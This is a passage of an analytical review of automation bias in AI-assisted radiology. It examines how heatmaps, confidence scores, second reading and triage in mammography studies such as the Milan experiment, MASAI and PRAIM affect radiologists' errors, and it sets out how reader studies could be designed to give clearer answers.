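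The table shows how often the altered category misled radiologists. In AI-first reading, this means they followed the wrong category. In AI-second reading, it means they changed a correct first opinion to match the wrong category.

| Order | Misled, AI alone | Misled, AI with heatmap | Crude odds ratio | Reported adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 0.38 | 0.56 (0.44–0.71) |
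| AI-second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) | 0.41 | 0.61 (0.48–0.78) |

The AI-first figures include errors that the radiologists would have made without AI. If those errors occurred in 10% of readings, automation bias fell from 26.1 to 7.8 percentage points. The 18.3-point reduction does not depend on the unaided error rate, as long as that rate did not change between sessions.

Radiologists made 33 fewer errors in AI-first reading and 30 fewer in AI-second reading. This is much more evidence than the two or three decisions behind the apparent benefit of boxes in the chest X-ray experiment. The two least experienced radiologists improved most, with their error rate in AI-first reading falling from 41.7% to 20.0%, but two people are too few to tell us much about inexperienced radiologists in general.

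The difference between the sessions is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the heatmaps caused it, or that they would help as much when an AI makes real mistakes.

### Whose mistake did the heatmap explain?

The researchers replaced the network's category on the screen with a different one. AuntMinnieEurope describes the heatmaps as showing the model's own areas of attention, which suggests they came from the unaltered network. The article does not explain how the researchers made the heatmaps for altered cases, which could matter a great deal.

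Suppose the network rates a mammogram as benign, category 2, and its heatmap is almost blank. The researchers raise the category to 3 and leave the heatmap alone. The radiologist sees a more suspicious category with almost nothing highlighted to support it, and may well ignore the category. If the network had assigned category 3 by mistake, the same calculations would have produced both the category and the heatmap, so the two would probably have agreed. A heatmap from the unaltered network could therefore help radiologists catch the researchers' errors more often than the network's own errors.

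The researchers could instead have used Grad-CAM to explain the altered category, since it can produce a heatmap for any category the network can choose. That would remove the most obvious mismatch. But the network had scored another category higher, so this heatmap might still look less convincing than one for a mistake the network actually made.

Data from the experiment could help settle the question. The network presumably made some mistakes of its own on the 140 mammograms whose categories the researchers left unchanged. If heatmaps also made radiologists less likely to follow those mistakes, the case for heatmaps would be much stronger. The published accuracy for these 140 cases, 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, does not separate right advice from wrong advice, or the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of the AI.

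The errors were also artificial in size, since every altered category was off by exactly one. The figures combine categories that the researchers raised with those they lowered.

### The third reading of the same mammograms

The radiologists used heatmaps only in the third and final session, so practice could explain part of the improvement, as it could for the boxes in the chest X-ray experiment. They had also seen the AI give 60 altered categories in the second session. In the Berlin simulator experiments, students who had seen an aid fail checked it more carefully afterwards. Similarly, radiologists who noticed that this AI was often off by one category might have followed it less in the third session even without a heatmap. The researchers could have checked this by giving half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second session instead of the third.

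Accuracy on the unaltered cases can't rule this out, because general distrust of the AI would lower it while practice would raise it.

### An odds ratio that does not fit the counts

An odds ratio compares how many readings went wrong for each one that didn't. For AI-first reading it is

(32/148) ÷ (65/115) = 0.38.

The reported adjusted odds ratio for heatmaps is 0.56, a noticeably smaller effect than the raw counts show. Applied to 65 errors in 180 readings, it would leave about 43 errors, but readers made 32 with heatmaps. For AI-second reading, the adjusted odds ratio of 0.61 would also leave about 43 errors, but readers made 31.

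The same six radiologists read the same mammograms in both sessions, so the gap can't be explained by differences in reader experience or image difficulty, which adjustment normally corrects for. The study's mixed-effects models allow for differences between readers and between images. This usually moves an odds ratio further from 1, but these odds ratios moved closer to 1.

The reported confidence interval, from 0.44 to 0.71, is narrower than 360 AI-first readings would normally produce. Treating those readings as independent gives an interval from 0.23 to 0.62, which is about twice as wide on the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios. The reported precision would normally require four times as many readings, or about 1,440. If the AI came first for half of all 200 mammograms, the radiologists made 1,200 AI-first readings over the two AI sessions. The model may therefore have included readings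 in which the advice was unaltered. Heatmaps would have had fewer errors to prevent in those readings, which could pull the odds ratio towards 1.

Alternatively, the researchers may have adjusted for something the heatmaps changed, such as reading time, which would have removed part of the heatmaps' effect. AuntMinnieEurope doesn't list the variables in the models. For the errors on altered cases, the plain counts are easier to interpret than the adjusted results. Both favour heatmaps, but no adjustment can separate the heatmaps' effect from that of the third session.

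### Earlier experiments found much smaller benefits

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heatmaps on a more realistic kind of error. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked what was causing it. Some AI predictions came from models deliberately biased to rely on irrelevant features such as the patient's age or weight. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without heatmaps.

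Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. Accuracy was thus about 2.3 points higher with heatmaps, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

This should have been a favourable test, because a heatmap that highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray gives a visible reason to doubt the prediction. The experiment was also large enough to be informative, unlike the 2023 mammography experiment that found no significant benefit from hand-drawn heatmaps. The interval for this larger experiment excludes a gain anywhere near the 18 points in the Milan experiment. However, the clinicians were not radiologists, and someone who rarely interprets X-rays may not recognise that the heatmap is highlighting the wrong place.

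*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice. In the study, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, read chest X-rays with a simulated AI. A local explanation highlighted the part of the X-ray that supported the advice, much as a heatmap does, while a global explanation showed example images from other patients with the same diagnosis.

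| AI advice | Correct diagnoses, local explanation | Correct diagnoses, global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

RSNA reports that the effect of right or wrong advice on physicians' accuracy depended on the type of explanation. Accuracy was 7.5 points higher with highlighting than with the other explanation when the advice was right, and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. On these figures, highlighting gives more correct diagnoses overall unless the AI is wrong more than three quarters of the time. But it did not help physicians detect mistakes, and with either explanation they gave the wrong diagnosis in roughly three out of four cases where the advice was wrong. The experiment had no unaided control.

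Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes another chest X-ray experiment, by Gaube and colleagues, in which marks on the X-ray accompanied the AI's advice. Internal medicine and emergency physicians became significantly more accurate with the annotated advice, while radiologists improved only slightly. All the advice was correct, so following it more often could only improve a physician's score, and the marks could look useful even if they don't help physicians spot wrong advice.

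A heatmap without advice may be even less useful. In a 2022 experiment, radiologists classified 200 suspicious lesions on mammograms (101 benign, 99 malignant) while seeing different parts of an AI's output. Seeing the heatmap alone did not help them. This is consistent with the Milan result, since a radiologist who sees only a heatmap has no recommendation to check against it.

### Written reasons may be easier to check

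Radiologists can check some written explanations against the image, such as "the mass has smooth margins," but a red patch on a heatmap contains no statement to check. LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists wrote diagnoses for real cases, including CT and MRI scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three outputs from a large language model: a single diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning about the image and the patient's history.

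Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, the best result of any group. Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses were more inclined to follow the model when it was wrong. LMU München suggests that a list can seem to cover every plausible diagnosis, so doctors think less about others.

This study has an advantage over most of these experiments because it included a group without AI. But the 12.2 points are an average across cases with right and wrong advice. LMU München reports that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists recognise errors, but it does not give error rates for the cases where the advice was wrong. A language model can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

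### What a confidence score can reveal

After the 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested the simpler approach of showing how probable the AI's answer is. This requires a well-calibrated score, but many AI scores are not probabilities. If a score is well calibrated, the AI is right about 90% of the time on images labelled "90%".

Even a well-calibrated AI makes some mistakes with high confidence. Suppose it reads 1,000 mammograms, 900 with 98% confidence and 100 with 70%. It will be wrong on about 18 of the confident readings and 30 of the uncertain ones. A radiologist who takes extra care over the 100 uncertain cases will give that care to 30 of the 48 errors. But if she looks less carefully at the other 900 because their scores are high, she becomes more likely to accept the 18 errors there. Confidence scores could therefore increase automation bias on the high-confidence cases while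 reducing it on the uncertain ones.

To test whether confidence scores expose wrong advice, a trial would have to report wrong-advice cases separately for high and low scores. Prinster and colleagues varied the AI's stated confidence, but they also varied the explanation to match. According to RSNA, high-confidence local explanations marked a more precise area than low-confidence ones, and high-confidence global explanations used more typical example images. A physician who seemed to react to low confidence may have been reacting to a vaguer mark.

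Presenting advice as a number does not by itself make people sceptical of it. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the wrong advice that misled early-stage residents was a numerical estimate of cancer risk. But a risk estimate does not show how reliable it is, and a warning that the AI's estimate was uncertain for a particular case might have helped them.

At the RSNA conference in late 2026, researchers presented an AI framework intended to provide this second kind of information for screening mammograms. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value (the share of women with a negative result who have no cancer) of 94.6%.

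These figures measure diagnostic accuracy but do not show whether radiologists used the framework or whether using it helped them overrule wrong advice.

The negative predictive value of 94.6% also indicates that cancer was far more common in this group of patients than in a screening population. If 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, software that called every mammogram negative would have a negative predictive value of 99.4%. With a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of, for example, 70%, a value of 94.6% would mean that about 36% of the women had cancer. An uncertainty score that is well calibrated in such a group may be badly calibrated in a screening programme, where nearly everyone is healthy.

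### Willingness to adopt is a different outcome

Researchers sometimes ask radiologists whether they like an explanation, which is easier than measuring its effect on errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiologists from eight British institutions to assess how far lung cancers had spread. Each radiologist staged three patients, assessing each one alone, again after seeing an AI recommendation, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heatmap for one patient, a plot of features for another and a decision tree for the third.

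The radiologists rated their willingness to adopt an AI with each type of explanation on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no change from an AI without explanations. The median ratings were 5 for heatmaps, 4.5 for feature plots and 4 for decision trees, all statistically significant, and six radiologists ranked the heatmap first. But across the roughly 30 cases, only one radiologist changed a patient's stage after seeing an explanation.

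The researchers deliberately gave each radiologist one wrong recommendation, but this produced only ten wrong-advice cases, spread over three types of explanation, and the statistical tests concerned the radiologists' ratings. A consultant radiologist provided the material for the explanations, to spare the radiologists the inaccuracies of real ones. This made the formats easier to compare but removed inaccuracies that hospitals would face.

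The test of usefulness was also lenient. Baskerville and colleagues compared the ratings with 1, the lowest possible score, which meant that an explanation provided no useful information. A rating of even slight usefulness therefore counted in an explanation's favour, and no rating could count against it. The significant results show that the radiologists found some use in the explanations, but not that the explanations would help them reject wrong advice.

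In interviews, radiologists said their confidence in the AI rose when a heatmap agreed with their own observations and fell when it revealed an error. A useful explanation should have this effect, but the evidence would be stronger if their decisions had also changed. However, radiologists who had already staged a patient correctly had no reason to revise their answer.

The systematic review of mammography studies by Pesapane and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the Milan experiment, found that none of the 14 included studies tested whether an explanation changed radiologists' decisions. The review covered peer-reviewed studies up to January 2026. Five supported their explanations only with examples that looked plausible. Seven measured the quality of the explanations on their own data, for instance by checking whether the heatmap highlighted a lesion, and two tested them on external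 data.

That count is slightly too low, because the 2022 experiment on suspicious lesions falls within the review's dates and measured how a heatmap affected radiologists. The search returned only 54 records from five databases, so it may have missed other studies.

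## Changing when the radiologist sees the AI result: second reading and triage

Hospitals can also change when radiologists see the AI's advice, without adding heatmaps or confidence scores to it. AI-second reading, often called second reading, withholds the output until the radiologist has formed an opinion, and background triage doesn't have to show it at all. The rationale for both is that advice can't sway a judgement made without it.

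### Telling readers to look first

Computer-aided detection (CAD) once came with an instruction to read the images before looking at the software's marks. In a British trial of the early 2000s, 50 readers read 180 mammograms with and without CAD. The marks appeared on a paper copy, and the researchers told the readers to look at the films in the normal way first. On average, the software made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

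Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) followed this up in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, which reports the experiment that Bernstein and colleagues later cited. They gave 20 of the trial's readers a new set of 60 mammograms and again told them to look at the films first. The set included 30 cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. Nineteen other readers then read the same set without CAD.

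| Mammograms | Correct with CAD | Correct without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| 11 cancers, marks in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% | +6 points |
| 12 healthy women, with marks | 92% | 87% | +5 points |

The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, including women whose cancers the software had marked correctly, so they may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The researchers could not randomise readers between the two groups, because they added the group without CAD only after the first group's results were surprisingly poor. As a rough allowance for this difference between the groups, subtracting the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers from the 25-point gap on unmarked ones leaves 16 points, or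 less if correct marks helped the readers with CAD.

That is still a sizeable omission effect among readers who were supposed to look first. As in the eye-tracking study, it is unclear whether they overlooked the tumours or saw and dismissed them, and Alberdi and colleagues consider both possible. Nobody recorded what the readers thought before they checked the paper. An unenforced instruction to look first may not prevent either kind of error.

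*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a reader study of a stricter arrangement, with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists. The workstation showed a CAD finding only when the reader clicked on that spot. Readers therefore could not take an unmarked image as reassurance, but if they overlooked a tumour, any CAD finding there stayed hidden. If they clicked on something they had noticed and no finding appeared, they could still take that as a reason to dismiss it.

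### Veterinary radiologists who had to answer first

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI results from the start. The other eight had to record their own answers before they could reveal the AI results, and could then revise those answers.

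AI-first readers reported 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for AI-second readers (p = 0.07, significant at the 0.1 level the researchers had set). The clearest evidence that the flags caused this comes from findings the AI rated close to 60%, the cutoff for flagging. Findings rated 59% and 61% should look much alike, but only those rated 61% are flagged.

| AI confidence | Reported by AI-first readers | Reported by AI-second readers |
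|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |
| Increase | 28 points | 15 points |

The AI-second readers gave nearly all their final answers before seeing any flags, so most of their 15-point increase must come from the findings themselves. The extra 13 points among AI-first readers are a fair estimate of what the flag added.

Showing the AI result later made readers more accurate when the AI was wrong and less accurate when it was right. On the findings that experts tend to agree about, readers who saw the AI result second were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw it first. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. At these rates, showing the result second gives more correct answers overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings.

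The 4-point benefit is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, is about −5 to 13 points. The 4-point difference is also a rough measure of automation bias in the AI-first group, because the AI-second readers changed their answers so little that their results are close to unaided reading. By that measure, the bias was far smaller than in the mammography and chest X-ray experiments. The readers had no clinical history for the dogs and knew that their answers would not affect an animal's treatment.

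The AI-second readers changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they kept their own about 95% of the time, although the AI was more accurate overall than they were. Showing them the AI's result late therefore protected them from its mistakes mostly by making them ignore it. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group.

AI-first readers were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, which could protect patients. They wanted one 11% of the time, compared with 6% for AI-second readers. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Accuracy scores for individual readers don't reflect how a colleague's opinion might have changed the report.

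Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI result from the start but asking for a written reason, or a second radiologist, when a reader disagrees with a high-confidence result on a critical finding. That might preserve the AI's usefulness, but it would make agreeing with the AI easier than disagreeing, even when the AI is wrong.

### What a second look costs

The obvious drawback of AI-second reading is the time it takes. Readers in both veterinary groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, which surprised the researchers. But there were so few readers that the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 80 seconds either side of zero, so AI-second reading could have been much slower. Readers in the AI-second group felt slowed down, rating the AI's effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group.

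The other drawback is that a radiologist may abandon a correct first opinion. The veterinary radiologists seldom changed their minds, but in the 2026 Milan experiment radiologists gave up a correct category for a wrong one about a third of the time, so showing the AI second offered little protection. The tasks may explain the difference, because to change an answer the Milan radiologists had to move one rating by one step, while the veterinary radiologists had to reopen a list of 33 findings.

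PRAIM, a study of the German screening programme, recorded far more revisions (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Its software includes a form of AI-second reading called the safety net. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without marks. If she calls it unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert shows her the region and prompts her to reconsider.

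Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group and changed their assessment for 1,077 of them (48%). A conference of radiologists then recalled 541 of these women, of whom 204 had cancer. The radiologists' original assessment had therefore apparently been correct for 873 of the 1,077 women. The conference decided not to recall 536 of them, but recalled the other 337 unnecessarily. That is 1.7 healthy women recalled for each cancer found, fewer than the roughly 4.6 in the AI group as a whole.

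Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but two radiologists read every mammogram, so the other radiologist might have caught some of them. It is also unknown how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for real cancers.

The safety net probably adds little reading time. The median reading took 99 seconds for examinations that the AI classified as highly suspicious and 30 seconds for those it left unclassified, but only 1.5% of examinations were in the first group. Averaged over all examinations, the extra 69 seconds come to about one second each. However, radiologists who know that an alert will follow may read less carefully the first time, and PRAIM could not measure that.

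*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. The AI could therefore influence people only at the conference. Hospitals with one reader per examination have no such conference, so for them AI-second reading means that the same radiologist reads the examination twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who read twice in this way.

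### What radiologists saw in MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest evidence on AI triage, because a computer randomly assigned each woman's examination to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, only examinations with the top risk score of 10 went to two readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what the readers saw:

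1. The score appeared in the worklist and again on the screen with the images. About a tenth of examinations received each score, and the riskiest 1% carried an additional flag.
2. After a first look at the images, the radiologist could see marks on suspicious regions if the score was 8, 9 or 10. Lower scores came with no marks.
3. She cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting. For the riskiest 1%, her instructions were to recall unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.
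4. For a score of 10, a second radiologist read the images, knowing what the first had decided.

This is quite different from the background triage that Baltzer proposed, because MASAI's readers knew the score before they saw the images. Lång and colleagues chose this order "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers. The trial therefore tested a way of using the AI's influence rather than removing it.

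*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's main results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

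### What radiologists saw in PRAIM

PRAIM was an observational study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual, and each could use either their ordinary software or a viewer with AI. The viewer's worklist put a "normal" tag on the 57% of examinations that the AI classified as highly unsuspicious, and had a tab for reading these one after another. The AI did not classify most of the rest. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one radiologist submitted their report from the viewer.

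Some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. This left the control group with more cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to the kinds of examination about equally likely to end up in either group, judged by which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them. This correction can't guarantee groups as similar as randomisation would.

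The table compares the two studies, with the AI group's figure first in each pair. MASAI's detection and workload figures are for the full trial and come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. MASAI's recall figures are for the first 80,020 women.

| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of group | Random | Radiologists' choice |
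| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Women recalled | 2.2% and 2.0% | 3.7% and 3.8% (adjusted) |
| Workload | 44% fewer readings | Two readers throughout |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 and 1.76 | Follow-up planned |

### Why good screening results can hide automation bias

Both studies suggest that screening with AI finds more cancers for about the same number of recalls. This is important for women, and a hospital choosing between whole screening procedures could reasonably act on it. But each AI procedure changes several things at once. In MASAI, the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the scores on the screen and the marks on the images. The overall result can be better even if one of these changes does harm.

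Suppose each group in a trial includes 400 women with cancer, and the AI gives 340 of them high scores and 60 low scores. The table shows how many cancers radiologists might find.

| | Two readers, no AI | AI triage with visible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 340 cancers with high scores | 270 | 310 |
| 60 cancers with low scores | 30 | 15 |
| All 400 | 300 (75%) | 325 (81%) |

These invented numbers produce about the same rise in sensitivity as in MASAI, yet readers find only half as many of the cancers with low scores. Even with these numbers, a researcher couldn't attribute that drop to the label alone, because a single reader would miss some cancers that two would catch.

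Lång and colleagues argue that access to the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms did not change. This rate does not measure omission errors. It could also stay the same if radiologists recalled fewer healthy women with low scores and more with high ones, which is roughly what the design was meant to achieve. Among the first 80,020 women, radiologists recalled about 1.1% of those without detected cancer who had scores of 1 to 9, and 7.8% of those who had a score of 10. The software never analysed the control group's mammograms, so there are no matching figures for radiologists who had not seen a score.

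The interval cancers also could not reveal a moderate loss of vigilance. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 in that first analysis, radiologists found six cancers. Suppose the low scores had made them miss half the cancers they would otherwise have found, meaning another six. In the full AI group of 53,043 women (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*), that would be about eight more missed cancers. The two groups had roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, and the difference between two such counts varies by about 13 by chance alone. Eight extra would not stand out, even if all of them surfaced before the next screening round.

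In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång said that her team was running the AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists in the two groups read low-risk and high-risk examinations. This may provide the missing comparison by showing how many cancers two radiologists find in low-scoring examinations when they have not seen the scores.

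### Cancers behind a low-risk label

PRAIM already allows a crude version of this comparison, because the software scored every mammogram but showed the result only in the AI viewer. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 such women, or 0.23 per 1,000. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers, about 16 more than they did. The ratio of the two rates is 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.00).

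This is consistent with the tag lowering radiologists' vigilance, and they read tagged examinations quickly, in a median of 16 seconds. But most tagged images are probably easier to read, and the study could not measure reading times in the control group.

Radiologists' switching between software could also explain the shortfall. A radiologist who noticed a suspicious spot on a tagged mammogram in the AI viewer might have moved to her usual software to examine it and written the report there. If the other radiologist also reported without the viewer, a cancer found this way would count in the control group.

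Neither explanation fits the recall rates well. Radiologists recalled 12.3 per 1,000 of the tagged women in the AI group and 10.8 per 1,000 in the control group. The AI group's rate should have been lower if its readers were less vigilant, or if the group had lost its suspicious cases to the other software. None of these figures are adjusted for differences between radiologists or sites. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists had used the AI viewer, which would dilute any effect of the tag.

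PRAIM therefore gives a reason to worry that "normal" tags cause missed cancers, but it does not prove that they do. Even if the tag accounted for all 16 missing cancers, the safety net found far more, at 204. A programme could also keep the safety net and hide the tag.

Only an estimate is possible for MASAI. A retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 45% of interval cancers. If the same was true of MASAI's 82 interval cancers, about 45 of the women scored below 10, so only one radiologist read their mammograms. Lång and colleagues cite research in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. At that rate, 9 to 14 of the 45 cancers would have been visible in hindsight, though probably fewer, because the software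 tends to give visible cancers higher scores. It is unknown how many of those a second reader, or a reader who had not seen the score, would have caught.

### Examinations that nobody reads

A programme could go further and leave low-risk examinations unread. This would eliminate automation bias on those examinations, since the AI would have no reader to influence, but no one could correct the AI's errors.

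Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists would have read 57% fewer examinations. The AI group would have detected 16.7% more cancers than the control group, instead of 17.6% more, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower than the control group's, instead of 2.5% lower.

The loss is small because the human check on tagged examinations found few cancers. Radiologists recalled 1,905 tagged women in the AI group to find 20 cancers. They took an average of 39 seconds per examination in the AI viewer. At that rate, reading all the tagged examinations once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found, and the programme has each one read twice. Some health services would decide that this time is better used elsewhere, although the women whose cancers were found might want the check kept.

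MASAI's figures are similar. Women with scores of 1 to 7 made up 76% of the AI group in the safety analysis but had only six of that group's 244 detected cancers (2.5%).

Such figures may make it look safer than it is for radiologists to stop reading scans with a reassuring AI label. They count only the cancers that radiologists found after seeing that label. If the label made radiologists less careful, they found fewer cancers than they would have without it, and the figures would understate the value of an unaided reading.

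Examinations that radiologists read without a label avoid this problem. An editorial by Yao and Chae (2026), *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian screening examinations. Sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers detected at screening. That is close to MASAI's 2.5%, which is mildly reassuring about the effect of MASAI's low scores. However, the Norwegian study used tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, and divided high from low risk differently.

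A retrospective study can't show how radiologists would read the examinations left after AI triage. Radiologists would know that the AI had flagged each one as suspicious, and cancer would be several times as common as in the full set of examinations. That higher prevalence can itself change how people read.

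## Designing a reader study that could give a clear answer

In a reader study, several radiologists read the same images under different conditions, outside patient care. This is the cheapest way to test a remedy for automation bias. Researchers can include as many cases with wrong advice as they need, and no patient is harmed when a reader accepts that advice. The experiments on boxes, explanations, videos and heatmaps were all reader studies, but a few avoidable design faults left most of their questions unanswered.

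### Faults that recur

| Experiment | Readers | Comparison | Unaided readings | Source of the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes on chest X-rays (Bernstein and colleagues) | 5 analysed | Box always last | Yes | A radiologist's choice |
| Explanations and videos (Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues) | 92 in seven groups | Random groups | No | A sham AI |
| Heatmaps on mammograms (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues) | 6 | Heatmap always last | Yes | The AI's category, shifted by one |
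| Heatmaps for hospital patients (Jabbour and colleagues) | 457 | Random groups | Yes | Deliberately biased models |

Jabbour and colleagues avoided most of the faults, but their readers were hospital clinicians and not radiologists.

In a study with five or six readers, one unusually cautious reader can change the result. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to other readers and images. The Singapore study it describes had 17 readers.

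Counting readings instead of readers can make a study look larger than it is. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, and the researchers compared the resulting 360 readings with the minimum sample size they had calculated. But readings by the same person tend to be similar, as do different people's readings of the same scan. The very experienced readers rated scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, both with and without the AI. Those 30 readings presumably came from only three people, so they are weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune to automation bias.

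If readers always use the remedy last, practice may account for its apparent benefit. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the usual precautions, which are to present images and tests in random order and to leave at least a month between readings of the same case. The gap alone is not enough, because readers may still remember how often the AI was wrong.

Another fault is to measure something other than error, such as how many answers changed or which explanations radiologists would adopt.

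### Harm from wrong advice and gain from right advice

A study of a remedy needs two outcomes. Harm is the basic measure of automation bias, the extra errors from wrong advice. Gain is its counterpart, the extra correct decisions, compared with unaided reading, on images where the AI is right. If e is the share of images on which the AI is wrong, then

net effect = (1 − e) × gain − e × harm.

Suppose that readers with an AI make 10 more correct decisions per 100 images than readers without one when the AI is right, and 30 more errors per 100 when it is wrong. A remedy cuts the extra errors to 12 per 100, but it also makes readers suspicious of correct advice, so the extra correct decisions fall to 6 per 100.

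| | Gain | Harm | Net effect if e = 10% | Net effect if e = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 30 | +6.0 | −2.0 |
| AI with the remedy | 6 | 12 | +4.2 | +0.6 |

When the AI is wrong on 10% of images, the remedy removes 60% of the harm from wrong advice, but readers do worse overall, making 42 extra correct decisions per 1,000 images instead of 60. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so a small drop in the benefit from each piece of right advice outweighs a large drop in the harm from each piece of wrong advice.

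In a test set where the AI is wrong on 30% of images, the same remedy would look like a success. It reduces harm by 18 points when the AI is wrong and gain by 4 points when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than 18% of images (4/22). A researcher who reported only overall accuracy on such a set could recommend a remedy that made practice worse. If the study reports gain and harm separately, a hospital can estimate the remedy's net effect at its own AI's error rate. The estimate is still approximate, because readers may trust a more reliable AI more, which would change both gain and harm.

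*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports results for students who interpreted examinations before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. Overall they gained 4.4 points, which implies that the AI was wrong on about 38% of the examinations. If the AI had been wrong on 5% and these two effects had stayed the same, the overall gain would have been 0.95 × 13.0 − 0.05 × 9.6 = 11.9 points.

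The formula can also compare two versions of an AI display. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, lay people judged used-car prices with an AI that was wrong 25% of the time. Explanations and separate advice for each type of data made them follow correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often and overrule wrong advice 8.4 points less often. The net effect was 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points.

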